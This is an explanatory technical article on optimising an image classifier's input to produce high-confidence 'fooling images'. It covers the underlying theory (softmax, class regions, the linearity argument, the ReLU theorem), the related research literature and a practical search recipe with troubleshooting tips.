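# Optimising a classifier's input to find confident answers far from its training data, and what those inputs show about its invariances

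## What it means to optimise a classifier's input

Input optimisation is a way to study a trained neural network by keeping the network fixed and changing its input in small steps to increase some quantity the network computes. When the network is an image classifier and the quantity is the probability of a class such as "starfish", the result is often a picture that the classifier labels "starfish" with a probability above 99% but that people would not recognise as a starfish. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) called such pictures "fooling images" in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. These images are evidence of how a classifier behaves far from its training data and which differences between images don't affect its answer.

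### From pixels to probabilities

The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) describes an image classifier as a function that maps a grid of numbers (height by width by colour channels) to a probability distribution over a fixed list of classes. Two image datasets recur in this literature. MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of the ten handwritten digits, and ImageNet, in its usual form, contains over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. An ImageNet classifier for colour photographs 256 pixels square takes in 196,608 numbers and outputs 1,000 probabilities.

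In between, the numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer computes new values, its activations, from those of the layer before. The last of these computations yields one raw score per class, the logit, which can be positive or negative and of any size. The article *Feature Visualization* (2017) suggests thinking of logits as the evidence for each class. A formula called the softmax then turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

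$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ the class in question and $z_j$ the logit of class $j$. If a classifier with the classes cat, dog and fox produces the logits 2, 1 and 0 for an image, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Their sum is 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The probability of "cat" can rise in two ways. If the cat logit rises from 2 to 7 and the others stay the same, the probability becomes 0.997. If the cat logit stays at 2 and the other two drop to −4, it becomes 0.995, although the evidence for a cat has not grown. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, say they work with logits because a high probability does not imply a large logit.

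Confidence is the probability that the final layer assigns to a class. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, interprets it as the likelihood that the prediction is correct. Ideally the two would match, but the softmax outputs a probability whether or not they do.

### Changing the input instead of the weights

During training the data stay as they are and the weights, the network's adjustable numbers, change. An algorithm called backpropagation works out how a small change in each weight would affect the error on the training images, and the training program moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, point out that input optimisation uses the same machinery with the roles exchanged: the weights keep the values that training gave them, and the image changes. In its plainest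 form the aim is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x P(y \mid x),$$

that is, to find the image for which the probability of a chosen class $y$ is highest.

The search relies on the gradient with respect to the input. This is a list with one entry for every pixel in every colour channel, and each entry tells how fast the objective would rise if that value went up slightly. One step of the search adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image:

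$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x P(y \mid x)$$

The number $\eta$ sets the step size. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the gradient would be the list of weights, the same for every image. In a deep network, the gradient is accurate only near the current image, so the program has to recompute it after each step. The score also has many local maxima, and the procedure reaches a nearby one, which may not be the highest.

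A little calculus shows what the softmax does to the search. Maximising the logarithm of a probability gives the same answer as maximising the probability, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_x \log P(y \mid x) = \nabla_x z_y - \sum_j P(j \mid x)\, \nabla_x z_j.$$

The term $\nabla_x z_y$ pushes the target logit up, while the sum pushes every logit down in proportion to its class's current probability. As $P(y \mid x)$ nears one, the two almost cancel and the steps shrink. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the logit because a search on the probability can succeed by lowering the scores of other classes. They also tried the probability and found the resulting pictures less distinct. *Feature Visualization* reports the same experience but leaves open another explanation, that the softmax makes the optimisation harder. The logit is probably the better target for producing a readable picture of a class,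 but the probability is the relevant quantity for finding out how confident the classifier can become.

The objective also has no term for how plausible the image is as a photograph. A patch of static that the classifier labels a starfish at probability 0.999 scores higher than a good photograph of a starfish at 0.98.

### Where the method came from

*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) introduced the technique under the name "activation maximization" to find out what a unit deep inside a network responds to. Erhan and colleagues searched the whole space of inputs because collecting the training images that activate the unit most would have required someone to decide how many to keep and what they have in common. They started from random pixels, followed the gradient of the unit's activation, and after each step rescaled the image to the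 average magnitude of the training examples. Their networks were small by later standards and were trained on digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels square. To their surprise, most of nine random starts led to roughly the same pattern for a given unit.

Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to a classifier trained on ImageNet, where each unit of the last layer stands for a known class. They started from a blank image and maximised a class's score minus a penalty on large pixel values. The resulting images contained recognisable parts of objects, but they did not report how confident the classifier was in them. Nguyen and colleagues used this tool for looking inside networks to test confidence. They followed the gradient of a class's probability until the probability reached 99.99%, and they also ran evolutionary searches.

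### Inside and outside the training distribution

An input is in-distribution if it could have come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Valdenegro-Toro gives the example of a network trained on cats and dogs. In-distribution inputs are images of cats and dogs with the breeds, poses, backgrounds and lighting found in the training set. Foxes, ducks and houses are out-of-distribution, and on his account so are cat breeds missing from the training set. He also distinguishes near out-of-distribution inputs, which are easy to confuse with the training data, from far ones, which look nothing like it.

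It is hard to say where the training distribution ends. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, illustrate this by brightening images from CIFAR10, a ten-class set of small photographs. Their classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of two, three and four. None of these drops marks the point where the images leave the distribution, and it is debatable whether some of the brightest still show a dog. They also cite a geometrical result of Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun. In spaces with as many dimensions as image data, even ordinary test images almost never lie between the training images, so on a strict reading only the training images themselves are certainly inside the distribution.

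In practice, researchers decide what counts as out-of-distribution to suit their purpose. *COOkeD* (2025), which presents a method for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, treats a known class under new lighting or in a new style as in-distribution, because a classifier ought to cope with it. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) leaves the definition to the application. It reports that most researchers mean new classes, while some include changes in appearance because these tend to hurt accuracy. Guérin and colleagues propose a cleaner rule and call a set of images out-of-distribution when a network's accuracy on it drops below a chosen threshold. The drawback is that the term then applies to a set of images and a particular network, rather than to a single image.

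Much of what an unconstrained search produces is coloured static, which is outside the training distribution under any reasonable definition. The choice of definition matters more when the search starts from a photograph or has to stay close to one.

A classifier can give confident answers to inputs far from its training data even when no one has searched for such inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on MNIST digits and then gave it pictures of clothing. Its output was more uncertain for a randomly chosen garment than for a randomly chosen digit about 97% of the time, but some garments still got answers with very little uncertainty.

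### Four kinds of synthetic input

Adversarial examples, fooling images, feature visualisations and model metamers can all be made by taking gradient steps on an input while keeping the model's weights fixed, which is one reason people confuse them.

An adversarial example starts as an ordinary image that the classifier labels correctly. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). Given an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$, they looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the classifier assign $l$ to $x + r$, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. In the standard illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) repeats, an altered picture of a panda still looks exactly like a panda to a person, but the classifier gives a different answer.

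The term also has a broader sense. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, quote a definition that covers any input an attacker designs to produce a wrong output, which would include fooling images. *Feature Visualization* also applies the term to the noisy patterns that an unconstrained search produces. The narrow sense is worth keeping because a tiny change that flips an answer is a different finding from a near-certain answer to an unrecognisable picture.

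A fooling image is an input that a classifier confidently assigns to a class people cannot recognise in it. It need not resemble any natural image. Tramèr and colleagues imagine a labelling oracle, in practice a group of people, that gives each input its true label or puts it in a "garbage class" if nobody could label it. The clearest fooling images belong in the garbage class, yet the classifier gives some class $y$ a probability $P(y \mid x)$ close to one.

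Feature visualisation can use the same objective, a class logit or probability, but it can also target a neuron or a channel (a group of units that respond to the same pattern at different positions) in the middle of the network. It aims to show people what excites the target, so researchers add constraints that make the image readable. An image that looks like noise fails as a visualisation, though it might still work as a fooling image.

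Metamers are inputs that differ physically but that a system processes as equivalent, according to *MAME*, a work on exploring metamers with human feedback. The term comes from the study of human perception. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) make model metamers without maximising anything, by altering a noise image until its activations at a chosen layer match those of a natural image.

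| | Usual starting point | Objective | Constraint | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | A correctly classified image | A different label | The change must be too small to alter what people see | How little does it take to change the answer? |
| Fooling image | Noise or a blank image | High probability for a chosen class | Often none beyond valid pixel values | Can the classifier be certain where people recognise nothing? |
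| Feature visualisation | Noise | Strong activation of a neuron, channel or logit | Penalties or transformations that favour readable pictures | What does this unit respond to? |
| Model metamer | Noise | The same activations as a natural image at one layer | None on appearance | Which differences has the network discarded by this layer? |

The categories can overlap. In a network whose layers run strictly in sequence, an input that matches a photograph's activations at one layer also matches them at every later layer, and so produces the same final probabilities. If the network classifies the photograph confidently, an unrecognisable metamer of it is therefore also a fooling image.

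### Invariance and sensitivity

A network is invariant to a change in its input if the change leaves its output, or its activations at some layer, the same. It is sensitive to a change that alters them. A good classifier should be invariant to lighting and position, because a chair is still a chair however it is lit and wherever it is in the frame. It should also be sensitive to the stroke that separates a 3 from an 8.

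Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, define invariance precisely using sets of inputs that a network maps to the same result. Two images may share all their activations at some layer, only their logits, or only the top-ranked class. Agreement at one layer guarantees agreement at later layers, but not at earlier ones. Some invariance is unavoidable in an ordinary classifier. A function that maps 196,608 numbers to 1,000 has to discard a great deal of information. Individual operations also discard information, such as the commonly used rectified linear unit, which replaces every negative value with zero.

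Useful and harmful invariances have the same form. Write $f(x)$ for the class that the network assigns to $x$ and $\Delta$ for a change to the image. In both cases

$$f(x + \Delta) = f(x).$$

Let $x$ be a handwritten 3. If $\Delta$ moves it slightly to the left and the network still classifies it as a 3, the invariance is desirable. Tramèr and colleagues show another $\Delta$ that alters only 20 pixels and turns the 3 into what people read as a 5. Networks with too much invariance still classify it as a 3. Both changes satisfy the equation, but only the second matters to the task. Jacobsen and colleagues call a change "nuisance" if it preserves the oracle's label and "semantic" if it alters that label.

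There is probably no easy formula for telling changes that alter an image's true label from changes that don't, so a person has to decide which are which. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a distance measure that always placed images with the same true label closer together than images with different ones would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier.

Whether a network seems too sensitive or too invariant can depend on the comparison. Suppose people read an image as a 5 and the network classifies it as a 3. The network seems too sensitive if we compare the image with a genuine 5 that it classifies correctly, since its answer changed and the digit did not. It seems too invariant if we compare the image with a genuine 3 that it also classifies correctly, since the digit changed and its answer did not. Jacobsen and colleagues note that both descriptions can fit the same input when the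 size of the change has no limit.

A fooling image for "starfish" and a photograph of a starfish have the same top-ranked class, but their logits may differ and their activations in earlier layers may have little in common. The fooling image shows that the classifier can reach this answer without the features people use to recognise a starfish. It does not show that the classifier is invariant to those features, because removing the arms from the photograph might still lower the "starfish" logit considerably.

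## Why classifiers can be certain about inputs unlike anything they were trained on

The usual image classifier is a discriminative model, trained to fit only $P(y \mid x)$, the probability of each class given an image. Since the softmax has no "none of these" option, the classifier in effect divides the whole input space among its classes. Photographs occupy a tiny part of that space. The rest is mostly static, and the training data hardly constrain which class the classifier assigns to it or with what confidence.

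### Large class regions

Nguyen and colleagues' leading explanation for fooling images was that, in a high-dimensional space, the region a discriminative model assigns to a class may be much larger than the area that class's training examples occupy. An image deep inside the region, far from any boundary, can then get a very high probability without resembling those examples.

Bayes' rule shows why $P(y \mid x)$ gives no warning:

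$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_j P(x \mid j)\,P(j)}$$

The denominator, $P(x)$, is the overall probability of the image, and dividing by it removes the effect of the image's rarity. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and a patch of static has probability $10^{-500}$ among cat pictures and $10^{-504}$ among dog pictures. The odds in favour of "cat" are then 10,000 to one, so its correct probability is about 0.9999. Even a classifier that had learned the true probabilities could therefore be almost certain about an image that practically never occurs.

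Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure how large the class regions are. They counted an image as part of a class's region if the classifier gave that class a probability above 0.9. They started from many different noise images, followed the gradient until each image was in the region, and estimated how many independent directions the resulting images varied along. For a standard CIFAR10 classifier, whose input images consist of 3,072 numbers, these images varied along about 3,060 directions, while photographs of a single class varied along about 10. For a standard ImageNet network, the figures were over 130,000 out of 150,528 for the optimised images and about 20 for photographs.

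If a classifier's output changes continuously with its input, any confident region contains a small ball of images and so has the full number of dimensions. The estimated dimension instead reflects how widely the search results are spread, and the search started from noise images that were already spread in every direction. The short distance the search had to move is more informative. Two random images of this size are separated by an average squared distance of 512, but in the least robust networks, the squared distance from a random image to a confident one was close to zero. In these networks, almost any noise image is therefore very close to an image that the classifier confidently assigns to a chosen class.

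### Whether a model of P(x) would help

A generative model learns the joint probability of images and labels, so it also gives $P(x)$, the probability of the image alone. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that such a model might be harder to fool, because one could discount a confident answer whenever $P(x)$ was low. They could not test this on ImageNet because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to it.

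Later results are mixed. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports that three families of generative model, trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, assigned a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those they were trained on. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues attribute this to the difference between probable and typical images. For example, if the 784 pixels in a picture of static vary independently around mid-grey, following a bell curve, the most probable picture is uniform grey, because every pixel then has its most probable value. Yet a sample almost never looks like that, because speckled pictures are far more numerous. An input can therefore have a high $P(x)$ and still be unlike the data. Nalisnick and colleagues' test for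 typicality caught several of the cases that plain likelihood had missed.

Generative models can also fail on inputs chosen to fool them. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attacked a generative model that misread only 0.88% of MNIST digits and raised its error rate to 97.5%. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) proves that even a near-optimal generative classifier cannot be guaranteed to detect adversarial inputs. In its experiments, generative classifiers were robust on MNIST but not at all robust on CIFAR10.

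*Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) reports a more favourable result. It pairs a CIFAR10 classifier with a diffusion model (a modern kind of generative model) and treats trucks as the out-of-distribution class. The classifier was rarely overconfident about a truck. When it was, the diffusion model's estimated likelihood for that image was still much lower than for images the classifier had labelled confidently and correctly. However, the trucks were ordinary photographs, which are an easier test than optimised inputs.

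Nguyen and colleagues' account of class regions therefore holds, although their remedy works only for some data and models. The account explains why confident answers can exist far from the training data, but not why a search finds one after such a small change to the input.

### A toy classifier

A linear classifier small enough to work out by hand fills much of this gap. Let it take greyscale pictures of 28 by 28 pixels, 784 in all, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and choose between classes A and B. The gap between the two logits is a weighted sum of the pixels,

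$$z_A - z_B = \sum_{i=1}^{784} w_i x_i ,$$

where half the weights are +0.05 and half are −0.05, scattered at random over the picture. For two classes the softmax reduces to $P(A \mid x) = 1/(1 + e^{-(z_A - z_B)})$.

A uniformly grey picture, with every pixel at 0.5, has a gap of 0 because the positive and negative weights cancel, so each class has a probability of 0.5. Raising the pixels with positive weights to 0.75 and lowering those with negative weights to 0.25 adds 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125 to the gap for each pixel, or 9.8 for all 784. The probability of A is then about 0.9999.

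Suppose instead that we toss a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel by 0.25. The contributions are the same size as before, but most of them cancel. Their sum typically has a magnitude of 0.0125 × √784 = 0.35, which gives a confidence of about 0.59 in one class or the other.

To a person, both pictures are static made of the same two shades of grey. They differ only in that one picture's pattern of ups and downs matches the signs of the weights. Coin tosses would reproduce that pattern with a probability of about $10^{-236}$. Even a confidence of 0.99 needs a gap of 4.6, which is 13 times the typical size for random moves. Aligned moves change the gap √784 = 28 times as much as random ones typically do, and this factor grows with the size of the picture. For a linear classifier with 196,608 inputs, it would be 443.

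The toy example also shows how images that the classifier labels confidently can be both rare and close to a plain grey image. If every pixel takes a random value between 0 and 1, fewer than one image in ten million reaches a confidence of 0.9. Starting from grey, however, shifting each pixel by 0.056 in the right direction, or about 14 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, is enough to reach that confidence.

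### The linearity argument

Goodfellow and colleagues put the same reasoning in general form to explain adversarial examples. Let $\eta$ be a change in which no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$. The change that raises a weighted sum the most is $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. If there are $n$ pixels and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the sum grows by

$$w^\top \eta = \epsilon m n .$$

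The effect grows in proportion to $n$, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same for larger images. Random noise has much less effect because its expected dot product with any fixed set of weights is zero.

Although a deep network is not a weighted sum, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks in use were linear enough to be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which earlier guesses had blamed on extreme nonlinearity. Designers had chosen components such as the rectified linear unit (ReLU) partly because near-linear behaviour makes training easier. If so, a single step computed from the gradient, as though the network were linear, should cause many misclassifications. To test this, they calculated the gradient of the training error with respect to each pixel of an MNIST digit and moved the pixel by 0.25 in the direction given by its sign. One deep network misclassified 89.4%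 of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. When they varied the size of the step, the logits rose and fell along conspicuously straight segments.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" extended its argument about linearity to fooling images, which it called "rubbish class" examples. A linear model gives more extreme answers the further an input lies from the data, so a fooling image need not be subtle. The paper tested MNIST classifiers on 10,000 images of pure noise, with each pixel drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The deep network assigned some digit a probability above 0.5 for 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8% in those cases. A plain linear classifier did so for 59.8% of the images. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose units respond only to inputs near a stored point, never did.

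About two thirds of the values in that noise fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so the samples were not valid pictures. The deep network's mistakes were also uneven across classes, with 45.3% classified as 5s and none as 8s. Reaching a chosen class took a little optimisation. On CIFAR10, one gradient step from a noise sample produced the desired class 75.3% of the time on average, but only 24.7% of the time for airplanes. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that Nguyen and colleagues' long evolutionary searches were unnecessary, except perhaps on ImageNet.

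The linear explanation is wrong if taken literally. A ReLU network is exactly linear only within small regions of its input space, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its adversarial version did not share such a region. The path between them crossed more regions than a path in a random direction. Salvatore and colleagues add that an attack of many small steps works better than one large step, which would be odd if the network were linear over the whole distance. But the toy argument only requires many small contributions to push the output in the same direction for long enough to add up, and the success of single-step attacks suggests that they often do.

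### The theorem about ReLU networks

For one family of networks, confidence far from the data is provable. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, consider networks built from fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, with ReLU or leaky ReLU units and average or max pooling. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides. Within region $l$ its logits are

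$$z(x) = V^l x + a^l ,$$

where the matrix $V^l$ has one row per class. Suppose that no $V^l$ has two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$ there is a class $k$ for which

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} P(k \mid \alpha x) = 1 .$$

In other words, multiplying all the pixel values by a large enough number makes the network as confident as one likes.

A ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between these two states, the network applies a fixed sequence of weighted sums and added constants. The units' states have finitely many combinations, so the input space divides into finitely many regions within which no unit switches.

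As $\alpha$ grows, the point $\alpha x$ moves outward along a ray. Each region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, so the ray cannot leave a region and come back. Because there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually enter one and stay there.

In that last region the logit of class $j$ is $\alpha \langle v_j, x \rangle + a_j$, where $v_j$ is the class's row of the matrix. The lead of the class with the largest slope $\langle v_j, x \rangle$ over every other class grows linearly with $\alpha$, so its softmax probability approaches one. "Almost every" excludes inputs for which two classes tie for the largest slope. The condition on the rows rules out two classes whose logits always change by the same amount, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine that a normally trained network would violate it.

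In the toy classifier, multiplying every pixel value by 28 raises the random picture's gap from 0.35 to 9.8, so scaling makes up for poor alignment. Dividing all logits by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, doesn't help, because a larger $\alpha$ cancels the division. Training doesn't remove the effect either, although Hein and colleagues devised a method that greatly lowers confidence on noise within the normal range. In an RBF network, by contrast, every unit's output approaches zero far from the stored points, so all classes approach the same probability.

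The theorem doesn't explain most of what happens with real images. Their pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, where 1 is white, but the scaled picture in the toy example has values of 7 and 21. The theorem guarantees nothing within the 0 to 1 range. It also doesn't let anyone choose the class, because each direction leads to whichever class has the steepest slope in that direction.

Hein and colleagues tested how far the effect carries over to valid images. They multiplied uniform noise until the network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1 for CIFAR10 and 1.5 for MNIST. After they clipped all values to the valid range, more than 98% of the images still got a confidence above 0.95 on each of four datasets. At a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, so the CIFAR10 images were typically near-white with some speckle. This is good evidence that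 classifiers can be confident about meaningless images within the valid range, but it comes from experiments on particular networks and does not follow from the proof.

Many current networks also fall outside the theorem because they contain layer normalisation, an operation that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that one such layer keeps the expected output bounded however far the input lies from the data. Their proof concerns infinitely wide networks trained to convergence by gradient descent. They also show that some weights fit the training data and still produce unbounded outputs, so the guarantee depends on how training proceeds. Bounded outputs can still give high confidence, since in a two-class problem an output 10 higher than the other class's gives a probability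 of 0.99995.

### Optimised inputs and merely unusual ones

Classifiers can also become less confident as inputs become more unusual. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) gave networks increasingly unusual inputs, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches of ImageNet classes. They measured how unusual each set was by how easily a simple model could tell it from the training data. The more unusual the inputs, the closer the predictions came to the best constant answer, the one a network would give if it had to ignore its input. For a classifier, that answer is the frequency of each label in the training data, or 10% per class when ten classes are equally common. The trend held across eight datasets, which included images and text.

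Their explanation is alignment, as in the toy example. Training makes each layer's weights respond mainly to the few directions along which the activations of training images vary. An unusual input's activations overlap less with these directions, so the activations shrink from layer to layer. The final output then comes mostly from the biases, constants that each layer adds regardless of the input, which together encode something close to the average label.

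This is compatible with the ReLU theorem because the theorem concerns inputs scaled up without limit, while Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis assumes inputs of limited size. They also report exceptions. Adversarial digits produced larger activations than the originals at every layer, and the predictions moved away from the constant answer, probably because the optimisation had aligned the inputs with the weights. Adding speckle to face images also broke the pattern in a network that estimates age, perhaps because the network treated uneven texture as wrinkles. An unusual input can happen to match what a network responds to, but optimisation searches for such matches.

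Hein and colleagues measured both cases on the same networks. Their noise consisted of random or shuffled pixels, blurred and stretched to full contrast. They then optimised each noise image for confidence, allowing no pixel to move by more than 0.3. The figures are average probabilities of the top class:

| Training data | Ordinary test images | Noise | Optimised noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.000 |
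| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.980 | 0.720 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.751 | 0.614 | 1.000 |

On every dataset, the networks were less confident about noise than about real images. Their average confidence on noise was still 0.825 for CIFAR10, which is far too high for images that show nothing, so reversion to the average label is only a loose tendency. Optimising the input removed the differences between datasets entirely.

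The available evidence suggests that newer architectures follow the same pattern. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) started from a black image and changed one randomly chosen colour value at a time, keeping each change that raised the probability of a target class. After 50,000 tries, the median confidence across the 1,000 ImageNet classes was 98.0% for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and 99.6% for ViT-B/16, a transformer, with fewer than 4% of the pixels changed. ViT-B/16 was the easiest network to fool even though it uses layer normalisation throughout, but it still needed about 13,700 tries to reach a median of 95%. Starting from random pixels made the search harder. So neither starting image produced anything close to certainty in a typical target class. Gupta and colleagues tracked only the target class, so the networks could have been confident in some other class at the start.

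Salvatore and colleagues tested CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption. White noise scored about 0.25 against a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", and real photographs that fit the caption scored only about 0.3. After optimisation, the noise scored above 0.6, both for meaningful captions and for a string of random letters.

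## Running the search

### The target

A search for a confident answer can aim at the probability of a class, the logarithm of that probability, or the logit. The gradients of the probability and of its logarithm can differ greatly in size. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_x P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)\,\nabla_x \log P(y \mid x).$$

A search on the raw probability begins and ends slowly because the gradient is small when the probability is near 0 or 1. If the classifier gives the starting image a one-in-a-million probability of being a starfish, the gradient of the probability is a million times smaller than the gradient of its logarithm. With two classes, the probability changes at a rate of $P(1-P)$ per unit of logit gap. This rate is 0.25 at even odds, but only 0.000001 at the start of this search and 0.0001 once the probability reaches 0.9999.

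Carlini and Wagner (2016) encountered the slow start in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, while looking for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen label. They balanced the size of the change against a weighted objective for the label. When that objective used the label's probability, its weight had to average about a million to have any effect.

Limited numerical precision can turn a small gradient into zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding a positive number below about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ to 1 gives exactly 1. With two classes, the leading class's computed probability is therefore exactly 1 once its logit is about 17 ahead. At a lead of about 104, the other class's exponential also rounds to zero, so a search on that class's probability has no gradient to follow. Van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, call the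 first failure absorption and the second underflow.

Either failure can make a network look harder to fool than it is. Van den Beemt and colleagues studied networks that seemed to become robust to adversarial examples when training continued long after they had fitted their data. They rescaled an overtrained CIFAR10 network's logits before computing the gradient, so that no two were more than 20 apart. The same attack then succeeded on practically every image. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, had similarly found that almost every entry of another CIFAR10 classifier's gradient was zero until they divided the logits by a constant.

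The logit's gradient does not fade in this way, but a higher logit doesn't guarantee a higher probability, because the logits of related classes may rise too. In *Are DNNs fooled by extremely unrecognizable images?*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2020) suspect that their searches did badly on ImageNet's many dog breeds because whatever raised the logit for "golden retriever" also raised those for "collie" and "dalmatian".

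For most searches the log-probability is the best target, provided the program computes it directly from the logits. Its gradient is strong while the probability is low, and any rise in another class's logit lowers it. A good alternative is Carlini and Wagner's preferred objective, the target logit's lead over the highest other logit, capped at a value the researcher sets. In a network with 1,000 classes, a lead of 11.5 guarantees a probability of at least about 0.99.

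### The starting image

Nguyen and colleagues began their gradient searches at the average ImageNet image. They added noise with a standard deviation of one grey level out of 255 to break the symmetry. Different draws of the noise led to different local maxima and so to different pictures. Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image, which was in effect the same starting point because their network took images with the training average already subtracted.

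Networks can classify plain canvases with high confidence. Kumano and colleagues found that one CIFAR10 network classified a plain red image as a plane with 97% confidence and a plain blue one with 95%. Another classified plain green as a plane with 99% confidence. Carlini and Wagner's MNIST network classified an all-black image as a 1 and an all-white one as an 8. The starting confidence for the target class therefore belongs in any report of a search, because a search for "plane" that starts from plain red on the first network can raise the confidence by at most three percentage points. A practical advantage of a black canvas is that the search must have changed every pixel that isn't black at the end.

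### Steps, pixel limits and stopping

Plain gradient ascent takes steps in proportion to the gradient, so it slows down when the gradient shrinks. Adam, an optimiser mostly used for training, divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. This keeps the steps at roughly the same size even when the gradient is small, though it doesn't help when the gradient is exactly zero. Carlini and Wagner found equally good solutions with plain gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam, but Adam was much faster.

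With a fixed step size, large steps overshoot near a maximum and small ones progress slowly far from it. Croce and Hein start with large steps and check progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the objective, their program halves the step size and returns to the best image so far. In tests on adversarial examples for 43 networks, with the log-probability as the objective, this method beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 networks, although the average gain was under one percentage point.

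Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner compare three ways to ensure this:

- The program can clip the image after every step. This is simple, but it interferes with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next.
- It can leave the values free and clip them inside the objective. A pixel that strays far above 1 then has a gradient of zero and may never come back.
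- It can optimise a free variable $w$ for each pixel and set $x = \tfrac{1}{2}(\tanh w + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1.

With the best objectives, the choice made little difference to their results. If a search using the third method is meant to start from black, the canvas has to be slightly lighter, because a pixel's value $x$ changes at a rate of $2x(1-x)$ per unit of $w$, which is zero at $x = 0$.

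The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* mentions two stopping rules, a target level of activation and a maximum number of steps. Most programs need both, since some searches never reach the target. Put together, a basic search looks like this:

1. Freeze the weights and put the network in evaluation mode, which switches off dropout and other random elements of training.
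2. Set $x$ to the average training image plus slight noise.
3. Normalise a copy of $x$ exactly as the training code did, run the network on it and compute $\log P(y \mid x)$ from the logits.
4. Backpropagate to get the gradient $g$ with respect to $x$.
5. Replace $x$ with $\mathrm{clip}(x + \eta\, g/\lVert g \rVert,\ 0,\ 1)$, and store the result if it is the best so far.
6. At intervals, halve $\eta$ and return to the best image if progress has been poor.
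7. Repeat from step 3 until the confidence is somewhat above the goal or the budget runs out.
8. Round the best image to whole grey levels, save it, load it again and measure its confidence.

The last step matters because image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If the linear classifier with weights of ±0.05 is enlarged to 196,608 inputs and the search starts from uniform grey at level 128, shifting each value by 0.00022 in the right direction raises the confidence from 0.5 to 0.9. That shift is about a seventeenth of a grey level, so rounding restores the plain grey image and the confidence returns to 0.5. If the search has moved each value by several levels, the rounding errors are unrelated to the weights and mostly cancel. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding rarely mattered when an attack changed pixels by 10% of their range, but that it could spoil their own much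 smaller changes. They fixed this by adjusting one pixel value at a time, which worked in every case.

Other faults also have recognisable symptoms:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The network misclassifies ordinary test photographs | Wrong normalisation, such as values from 0 to 255 where the network expects a smaller range, or colour channels in the wrong order | Copy the preprocessing from the training code and check the accuracy again |
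| The gradient is zero from the first step | A saturated softmax | Compute the log-probability from the logits, rescale the logits or use 64-bit arithmetic |
| Confidence jumps up and down | Steps that are too large | Halve the step size and return to the best image |
| Some pixels reach 0 or 1 and never move again | Clipping inside the objective | Clip after each step or use the tanh formula |
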